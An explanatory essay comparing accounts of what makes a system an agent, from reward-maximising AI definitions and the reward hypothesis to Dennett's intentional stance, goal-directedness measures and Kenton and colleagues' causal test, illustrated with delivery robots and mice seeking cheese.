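From then on, the second robot only has to look up the largest number for its current state, and it makes the same trips as the first. Under the AI account, both are agents. Russell and Norvig note that a utility-based agent can learn which action is best without learning how that action changes the environment. Under the working definition, only the robot that calculates is an agent, because the other neither models the street nor plans.

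Many people share the intuition behind this working definition. The essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses two tic-tac-toe players, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks up every move in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems driven by a goal. The essay compares this difference to the one between model-based and model-free learning.

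Suppose the city announces that the chance of a blockage has risen to 0.8. The planning robot recalculates the value of the short route as −2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than 3, and takes the long route that same morning. The other robot keeps taking the short route until enough slow trips have lowered its stored number. It never switches if its developers have turned off learning. But the planner may do worse if its map contains a wrong travel time, because it may keep choosing the wrong route, while the other robot's numbers come from real trips.

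Tables can also become too large to store. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table listing the right move for everything a chess program might have perceived would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Developers therefore train neural networks to estimate the value of unfamiliar situations from similar ones. It is harder to be sure that such a network contains no world model, and some proofs suggest that sufficiently capable agents must have one.

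### AIXI and LeCun's architecture

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes reward maximisation to its limit. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, whereas the planning robot starts with a list of states and their probabilities. AIXI discards programs that don't match what it has seen so far. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight, so a program three bits longer than another counts one-eighth as much. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over a set number of future steps, averaged across the remaining programs using these weights. It meets the working definition as fully as any system could, but no computer can run it, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually output.

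In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design that matches the working definition almost part for part. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions. A cost module scores the predicted results, giving better ones lower scores, and an actor module searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. The design also includes a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the other modules for each task.

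The cost module has two parts. The first, which designers set in advance, measures immediate trouble such as damage or a low battery. The second, a critic, learns to predict how much trouble will come later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside and the system has to discover what produces it. LeCun's design computes the cost internally, so the actor can work out how a small change to a plan would affect the score without trying it. The system also has a second mode, in which the actor responds directly to the current state without planning, and it can use the results of earlier planning to train these responses. A delivery robot built this way might plan its first hundred trips and then drive the route without planning.

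### Separating the world model from the goal

In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are facts about the environment. A robot that plans needs its own model of them, which may be wrong. In a formulation from September 2026, Levine makes this world model part of the agent and keeps it separate from the goal. The goal is a utility function u(τ), where τ is a whole run of states, observations and actions. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected u under its own model.

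Because the model and the goal are separate, different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot without the side-street option takes the long route. It may aim to minimise travel time and put the chance of a blockage at 0.6, or it may aim only to arrive within 8 minutes and put the chance at 0.3. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the model and the goal from behaviour alone.

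An agent's goal can also be a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, as in a tradition from theoretical neuroscience that Levine sets beside the first. A creature that gives almost all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold "surprising" and puts on a coat. The logarithm of each probability serves as a utility, so assigning 0.9 to arriving on time and 0.1 to arriving late gives utilities of about −0.1 and −2.3. This kind of agent also values information directly, so it would have some reason to drive to the corner just to find out whether the street is blocked, whereas a pure utility maximiser would want to know only because it could then deliver sooner.

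### Can a reward express every goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can treat everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is true, the AI account leaves nothing out by describing goals as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that whether it is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

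One of the ways Abel and colleagues defined a goal was as a set of acceptable policies. They asked whether a designer can always find a reward function under which exactly those policies are optimal. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, and proved that some goals have no such reward function. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state.

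A delivery robot could easily face this problem. Suppose it makes one trip every morning and one every afternoon, by Elm Street or Oak Street, and its owner wants it to use both streets each day, in either order, so that neither gets too much noise. Call the morning rewards m(Elm) and m(Oak), and the afternoon rewards a(Elm) and a(Oak). The acceptable days are worth m(Elm) + a(Oak) and m(Oak) + a(Elm), and the unacceptable days are worth m(Elm) + a(Elm) and m(Oak) + a(Oak). Both pairs have the same total because they contain the same four rewards, so the acceptable days cannot each be worth more than both unacceptable ones. This is true even if the afternoon rewards are discounted.

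The owner can get around this by adding the morning's street to the description of the afternoon state. The robot can then earn a point in the afternoon for taking the street it didn't use in the morning. So whether a reward can express this goal depends on the list of states, just as an economist's test of consistency depends on the list of outcomes.

Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found an efficient procedure that produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The designer has to know the environment to use it, because a goal may have a suitable reward function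 in each environment but no single one that works in all of them.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among lotteries over histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some reward can express the goal, because each step can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom. Adding the same first step to two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a number from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories. A Markov reward and a discount for each step can express a goal if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

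The fifth axiom allows an earlier step to weaken or eliminate a preference between two continuations, but not to reverse it. The owner's goal violates the axiom because a morning on Elm Street makes Oak Street the better choice for the afternoon, while a morning on Oak Street makes Elm Street better. Abel and colleagues also describe a designer who cares what the system would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude that case earlier in their argument by assuming that goals concern only what happens.

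Some goals fail the original four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a goal written as a reward can't include outcomes that are impossible to compare or that lack a common scale. Bowling and colleagues show that goals that maximise one reward while keeping another within bounds can also fail the axioms. Suppose an owner wants the highest average reward from a robot, as long as the average chance of a collision is at most 1 percent a day. Careful driving earns 3 with no risk, and fast driving earns 6 with a 2 percent risk, so the owner prefers careful driving. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot in the depot half the time, with no reward and no risk. Careful driving then averages 1.5, while fast driving averages 3 with a risk of exactly 1 percent, so the owner prefers fast driving. This reversal violates independence, and no penalty for collisions can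 reproduce it. A penalty above 150 points makes careful driving better with or without the coin toss, and a smaller one makes fast driving better in both cases.

Designers can express more goals by using several rewards at once. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that a suitable set of rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose actions at random. The owner who wants to spread the noise could count trips on each street separately and require at least one trip per street each day. Robots that follow such requirements, or that stay within a fixed limit on risk, have goals in the ordinary sense, even where no single reward function could express those goals.

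## The interpretive account: agency is a useful description

According to the interpretive account, a system is an agent if supposing that it has certain beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour well, and better than other available descriptions do. An observer works out what the system would do if it had those beliefs and goals, then watches what it does. The observer doesn't need to know what rewards a designer chose, as the developers of a delivery robot do. The test can therefore be applied to a wolf, for which nobody chose rewards, or to an unfamiliar machine whose makers' aims are unknown.

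### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the idea behind this account in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Suppose someone playing against a chess computer wants to predict its next move. She could trace the electric currents through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. Dennett calls this the physical stance. She could also assume that the machine works as its designers intended and follow its program step by step, which is the design stance. Or she could assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and look for the best move. This is the intentional stance. By 1971 the best chess programs were so complex that even their designers had no other practical way to predict their moves.

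Each stance leaves out details, at the risk of making wrong predictions. Anyone who can read an alarm clock can predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. That prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and then we can predict what it will do only by using physics. Predictions from the intentional stance also fail when a system works as designed but the design is poor, as with a chess program that regularly misjudges endgames.

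*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains how an observer makes such a prediction. The observer attributes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has had the chance to learn, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. The observer then predicts that the system will do what would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, the observer would predict that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese. The method often leaves several possibilities open. In chess, it typically narrows the legal moves to about half a dozen.

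In 1971 Dennett wrote only that people can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he set aside whether the systems really have any. By 1981 he held the stronger view that any system people can reliably predict this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This goes well beyond Friedman's "as if" argument, which justified a way of predicting where leaves grow without claiming that leaves have aims.

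On the stronger claim, everything seems to count as an agent. A lectern, for example, behaves just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that this description adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

A thermostat is a harder case, because people do get some use out of thinking that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Dennett accepts it as an extreme case of something with beliefs. It has very few, and they are hardly about anything, because the same mechanism with a different sensor and switch could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it eyes that can detect people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. As a designer adds more of these abilities,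 the machine can do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and its beliefs about heat and this room become more definite. An observer can therefore infer something about the inside of a complex system from its predictability.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a test under which we attribute goals to a system only when they unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single physiological mechanism explains just those behaviours. "It wants food" describes what they have in common. A thermostat fails the test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

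On Dennett's account, an agent doesn't have to plan. By assuming that a delivery robot wants to deliver parcels quickly and knows the streets, an observer can predict the robot that looks up stored values as well as the one that calculates its route. When news of roadworks arrives, only the second robot responds at once, so the assumption no longer predicts the first. The observer can keep the description by adding that the first robot didn't understand the news. But if the observer has to add many such exceptions, the description will end up about as long as the robot's table of stored values.

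### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They left out the design stance and compared two kinds of hypothesis. A device hypothesis describes the system as a rule that converts inputs into outputs. An agent hypothesis gives the system a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, then uses Bayes's rule to update those probabilities according to how probable each kind makes the observed behaviour.

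Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, while describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the room near the right temperature", are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, plays well even without searching ahead. It is much easier to describe as an agent because "it wants to win at go" is short, whereas a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

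In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moved up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered every rule that picks the next move based on the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 combinations of last move and square, each with four possible next moves, which makes about 10¹⁴ strict rules. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon. Both hypotheses allowed for occasional exceptions. The scores below are the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower score means a better fit.

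| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
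| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 6.85. The moves were therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, which raised the probability that the triangle was an agent from 0.5 to 0.999. The trip to the blue balloon shows that an agent can also be inefficient. That balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions would rarely have led there.

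The results depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. For the triangle that changed its target, the agent hypothesis scored 30.30 when agents could switch goals. With fixed goals it scored 92.14, so the device hypothesis would have won. The agent hypothesis also could not explain the wall-follower as an agent that wants to avoid walls, because the only goals on the list were balloons. The random triangle came out as a device with a probability of 0.92, but giving every direction a probability of one quarter would have scored about 138.6, better than either hypothesis.

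Whether agency is a useful description also depends on the observer's computing power. Orseau and colleagues discuss an ideal observer who considers every possible program as a device and gives shorter ones more weight, as AIXI does. One of those programs can take any goal and work out how to pursue it. The best device description is therefore longer than the best agent description by at most the length of that program, however long the observer watches. But such a program would be a device in name only, because it contains a goal and a method for pursuing it.

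Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, propose a test that doesn't compare predictions. They start with a machine's internal states and a task in which it can't see everything that matters. They then check whether each internal state can stand for a belief, whether these beliefs change correctly with new evidence, and whether the machine always takes the best action given its current belief. A delivery robot that follows the engineer's instruction could pass, even though it has never calculated a probability. Its "barriers seen" state can stand for a 0.6 chance of a blockage, and the robot takes the best route for that chance.

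### A mouse that usually goes for the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, used Dennett's idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. It knows where the cheese is and moves toward it with a probability of 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it is trying to get the cheese than by guessing at random.

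1. The hypothesis has to cover clumsy mice as well as perfect ones. For each level of success, the observer therefore assumes that the mouse's behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. With these utilities, the probability of moving toward the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always moves toward the cheese.
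2. The observer picks the β that predicts the mouse best. A probability of 0.8 toward the cheese and 0.2 away from it requires e^2β = 4, so β is ln 2.
3. The next step is to average the logarithm of the probability given to each move: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.50.
4. Random guessing gives each move a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

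| Chance of moving toward the cheese | Best β | Average log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | ln 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −ln 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0 | Minus infinity | 0 | 0.69 |

The score measures the evidence for the best hypothesis over random movement. If the mouse gets the cheese on eight trips out of ten, the best hypothesis makes that record 0.8⁸ × 0.2² / 0.5¹⁰, or about 6.9, times as probable as random movement does. If it succeeds on all ten, the ratio is 1,024. A choice among more options can provide more evidence, so the maximum score for one decision is ln 4, or 1.39, with four directions, compared with 0.69 with two.

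A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs toward it, because neither record is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the scores for doing worse than chance negative. They also proved that multiplying all the utilities by the same number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. This would not hold if the observer in the example had fixed β at 1, because doubling the utilities would then have made a perfect mouse look more goal-directed.

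When observers don't know the goal, they can try a family of utility functions and take the highest score. If the only outcomes are "cheese" and "no cheese", there are effectively three to try: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. Observers have to choose the outcomes carefully, because any behaviour fits some utility function. If the outcomes include the mouse's own movements, every mouse that always reacts the same way gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would tell us little.

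They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where a program has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. Scores fell toward 0 as they made the program act more randomly. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four squares in each of two directions. The score for the true reward dropped, because reaching a big target is weaker evidence that the program was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the program always headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal that included only those squares still fit its behavior.

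These experiments were small, and the calculation may become impractical in larger environments. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters, so two programs that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores.

### The observer's frame of reference

Choosing the outcomes is one of several decisions an observer has to make before measuring anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on such decisions, which together form a reference frame. They argue that each of four conditions for agency depends on the frame: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

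The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Where we draw an agent's boundary can also affect whether the agent plans. In the case of the delivery robot that follows the engineer's rule, the machine alone doesn't plan, but an agent that includes both the machine and the engineer who worked out the rule does.

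*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency (2026)* raises the problem of an infinite regress for this view. If an outside agent must draw a system's boundary, that agent needs a boundary too, which another agent must draw, and so on. The regress arises only if a boundary can't exist until someone draws it. An interpretive account can avoid it by preferring the boundaries that allow good predictions, since they would allow them even if nobody had thought of them.

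A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its action, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. But whether something counts as a source in a causal model depends on which variables the model includes. A thermostat looks like the source of its switching if the model contains only the room and the switch, but less so if the model also includes the person who set the dial.

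An observer can attribute a goal to anything that has outputs. Abel and colleagues mention a rock that "wants" to roll downhill and a broken thermostat that "wants" 20 degrees whatever happens. The observer needs another principle, such as a preference for simple or useful goals, to dismiss these goals as meaningless.

Whether a system adjusts depends on what counts as a change. A robot given the instruction "if there are barriers in the image, take the long route" responds to what it sees, but the instruction never changes. Someone who reserves "adaptive" for systems that learn would therefore not call this robot adaptive.

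Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples don't show that all frames are equally good. They also mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame.

### One ant colony, several agents

Many ants lay a scent trail when they carry food back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and add to the scent, so the trails to rich food sources get stronger, while the trails to exhausted ones fade. If someone blocks a path or moves the food, the traffic soon shifts, although no ant directs it.

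An economist can describe this colony as a market. The strength of a trail works like a price, drawing workers to where they can collect the most food, and the model helps predict how the ants will divide themselves between two sources. A biologist can describe the colony as a single organism and the ants as something like its cells. This makes sense of workers that never breed and die defending the nest, which would be baffling if each ant were trying to leave as many offspring as possible. A cognitive scientist can describe the trails as a memory and the distribution of workers as attention. How quickly the scent fades then determines how long the colony "remembers" a source that has run out.

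The economist treats individual ants as the agents, while the biologist and the cognitive scientist treat the colony as the agent. These descriptions are useful because each gives researchers something to measure, and the measurements can show that a description is wrong. This holds even though, as sceptics can rightly point out, no ant pays another and the ants behave the same way whoever is watching.

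*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares descriptions of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze. A control theorist can model it as a network of tubes that each correct their own departures from a set level. That model predicts that the slime mould will recover quickly from disturbances but won't improve from one maze to the next. Developmental biologists, who treat regions of the organism as parts with local goals, expect it to adapt to unfamiliar challenges. A computer scientist sees an optimisation process that slows down predictably as the maze gets bigger. Hallgren thinks that many cognitive scientists would refuse to call it an agent because it has no memory system and no representation of the maze. These views lead to different predictions, so experiments can favour one over another. Hallgren holds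 that different views succeed in different settings.

### Missing cheese, particular cheese and rival mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections start with the mouse example.

If there is no cheese, nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The same is true of a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is 0 whenever a system can't affect the outcome, so a mouse that searches frantically gets the same score as one that sleeps. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

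They are right about this, but the score measures evidence, and the mouse's behaviour in an empty maze gives no evidence about whether it seeks cheese. Observers can watch the mouse in a maze with cheese instead. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method that estimates what a system is capable of and then compares its behaviour with the best it could do. This would separate a lack of ability from a lack of interest, at least for goals that the system can sometimes reach.

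Identifying the exact goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and it might want it now or later. The measure tends to give narrower goals higher scores. Suppose a maze has four exits, three of them with food, and the mouse always uses exit A, the nearest. If we assume the mouse wants food, we give each of the three exits with food a probability of one third, which beats random guessing by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If we assume it wants the food at exit A, we predict its choice perfectly and the score is ln(4), or 1.39, so the narrower goal scores higher even if any food would have satisfied the mouse.

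An experimenter can often separate such goals by changing the situation. If the food disappears from exit A and the mouse goes to exit B, it wanted more than the food at A. But each experiment leaves other distinctions untested. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)*, experiments can identify a goal in principle if the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and if the system maximises utility perfectly and carries its goal over to every new environment. Few real systems meet the last two conditions.

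Dennett would say that the mouse may not have a more exact goal to find. He thinks that very specific desires usually depend on language. A diner who orders baked beans and then has to say how many ends up with a more precise desire than he came in with. On Dennett's account, if no possible experiment would distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants yellow food, there is no further fact about which it wants. This seems reasonable for mice, but it is less reassuring when the untested difference might matter later, for instance if the only yellow food so far has been cheese.

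Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse that wants the same cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything outside the mouse as an environment with fixed probabilities, but a rival's behavior doesn't have fixed probabilities. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or can't smell well. Whether a bluff is worthwhile depends on how the mouse watching will judge it. Game theorists can look for a Nash equilibrium, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

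This seriously limits the measure, but it is a weaker objection to the intentional stance, which people routinely use on one another without calculating equilibria. Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that people don't go beyond two or three levels of "she thinks that I think". An observer who assumes the players have the same limit may predict them better than one who assumes they reason perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

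Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters alone which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that a network's parameters don't directly encode its goals, because many different sets of parameters can perform the same task. The result is limited, since the tasks were artificial and other researchers usually examine a network's activity while it runs, not its raw parameters.

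### Relative or arbitrary

Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Neither figure is arbitrary, because anyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and physicists have rules for converting one into the other. Agency is similar in that observers who agree on the system's boundary, the possible outcomes and the rival hypotheses will get the same score for the mouse. But nobody has an equally general rule for converting an economist's description of an ant colony into a biologist's.

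Dennett argues that the observer chooses the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone, without needing to think of people as having beliefs and desires. He argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that the stockbroker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with different finger movements or words, and that the market would have reacted in much the same way.

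Dennett (1991) makes the idea more exact in *Real Patterns*. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows a row of black bars with a few dots out of place, describing it as "black bars, with these exceptions" takes fewer bits. A pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. Ascribing goals to a wolf makes the description of its behaviour much shorter, but ascribing them to a lectern doesn't shorten the description of what it does.

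The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that often fails, and Brown uses a complicated one that fails less often but takes more work. Both get rich, an advantage they wouldn't have if they bet on patterns that weren't there. Yet there may be no fact about which of them has found the true pattern.

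On this account, whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's frame, but the choice of frame isn't arbitrary as long as the observer judges frames by how well they predict. The economist and the biologist can both be right about the ants, because they are predicting different things. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill, however, adds nothing to what an observer can already predict from gravity. Systems like the thermostat fall in between. Describing their goals is about as short and accurate as describing their mechanisms, so the choice between the two descriptions is close to a matter of taste.

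## The causal account: an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. An observer who only records what a system does can mistake an accident for a purpose. The paper gives the example of a rock that rolls into a pipe and happens to be exactly the right size to block it. The rock stops the water as well as one an engineer might have picked, but it isn't an agent under this definition, because it would have rolled into the pipe even if doing so didn't stop the water.

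If a system acts in order to get a certain result, it should act differently once that action stops producing the result. The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as "moved by reasons". A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes this test, because it would change its price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe fails, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

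The causal test also works for very simple behaviour. A system that makes one choice between two actions can still change that choice when the actions' effects change. Orseau and colleagues' method is little help with such a system, because it favours the agent description when that is shorter than a mechanical one, and a full list of what the system does is already short.

### The mouse on the ice

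In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one.

If the mouse tries to go right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left and find it there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its chance of success is therefore 0.70. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

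An experimenter can now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or change the slipping so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

| | Cheese on the right with probability 0.9 | Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75** | Right 0.70, left 0.30 | Right 0.30, left 0.70 |
| **Mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.25** | Right 0.30, left 0.70 | Right 0.70, left 0.30 |

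Either change alone makes left the better choice. On this account, a mouse that knows about the change and switches to left is an agent, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right is not, even though the two behave identically until the change is made. The method changes one thing at a time because making both changes at once would make right the best choice again, and the two mice would still behave identically.

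### Variables and their mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues describe the mouse's situation with three ordinary variables: the direction it chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. They then give each one a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the rule for where the cheese appears. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy.

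Picking the mouse up and putting it down in the left-hand square changes its position once. Treating the ice so that the mouse usually slides backwards changes the mechanism, and the mouse can adapt only to this kind of change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same squares again and again. A change to a mechanism lasts through every round, so the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter records its new policy once its behaviour settles. A change to an ordinary variable happens in a single round after that, too late for the mouse to learn from it.

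Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't influence one another. For example, air gets colder with altitude by the same law in Nepal as in the Netherlands, even though the two countries' altitudes differ. Agents break this assumption. The mouse's policy, for instance, depends on the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese, and in causal terms this dependence makes the mouse an agent.

Kenton and colleagues use an example to explain how an arrow can run from the cheese to the policy even though the mouse gets the cheese only after choosing. In their example, a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. How the machines pay affects the program's reward in round one, and that reward affects its policy in round two. If a modeller leaves out the first round's choice and reward, a direct arrow remains from how the machines pay to how the program chooses, and this arrow summarises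 what the program learned in earlier rounds.

### From experiments to agents

The first of Kenton and colleagues' algorithms works out which variables depend on which, and why:

1. Take any two variables, mechanisms included. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds. The mouse example has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs to check.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, check whether the response is to something valued for its own sake. To do this, make everything downstream of the first variable stop depending on it. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so it values its position only as a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so the mouse's response to changes in the cheese survives this check.
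3. Check that the response happens for the sake of an effect. Make everything downstream of the second variable stop depending on it. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, an agent stops adjusting its choice to the cheese. A mouse that turned left merely because the rearranged squares looked strange would carry on doing so.

If an arrow between mechanisms passes both checks, the second algorithm labels the variable at its head a decision and the variable at its tail a utility, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. It assigns decisions and utilities that these arrows connect to the same agent, and labels every other variable chance. Here the mouse's direction is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is chance.

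Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the players, their decisions and their utilities exactly, under five assumptions:

- **Connected agents.** Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, every decision and utility it has is linked to the rest by cause and effect, and no such links join it to another agent's.
- **Perfect play.** Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation.
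- **Consistent tie-breaking.** An agent never switches between equally good policies for no reason.
- **Only decisions adapt.** No other variable's mechanism responds in a way that would pass the checks.
- **Free experiments.** The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way at all.

The perfect-play assumption excludes most real mice and firms. The assumption that only decisions adapt rules out in advance anything that passes the checks without being an agent. The theorem therefore shows that the method finds every ideal player in a game, but not that whatever passes the checks is an agent. Under weaker conditions, the method still finds decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

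Kenton and colleagues also give two cases that violate the first assumption. In one, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly, and both have the same utility. The second algorithm merges the robot and the person into one agent. In the other, a player's choice affects only the other player's utility, and the algorithm wrongly classifies that choice as chance.

### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen policies

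Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The interpretive account gives a less definite answer, because it treats the choice between describing the thermostat by its goals and by its mechanism as almost a matter of taste.

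They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Developers usually freeze a system's policy after training, so the system keeps doing what used to earn rewards even if its actions now have different effects. The frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. For example, the delivery robot that looks up stored values adapts to roadworks only while it is still learning.

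A frozen policy can look more adaptive than it is. Suppose a trained program always heads for the cheese it can see. When someone moves the cheese, the program changes direction only because its fixed rule has received a different input. If the controls are reversed so that "left" moves the program right, it will still choose "left" when the cheese is on its left, and will walk away from the cheese every time.

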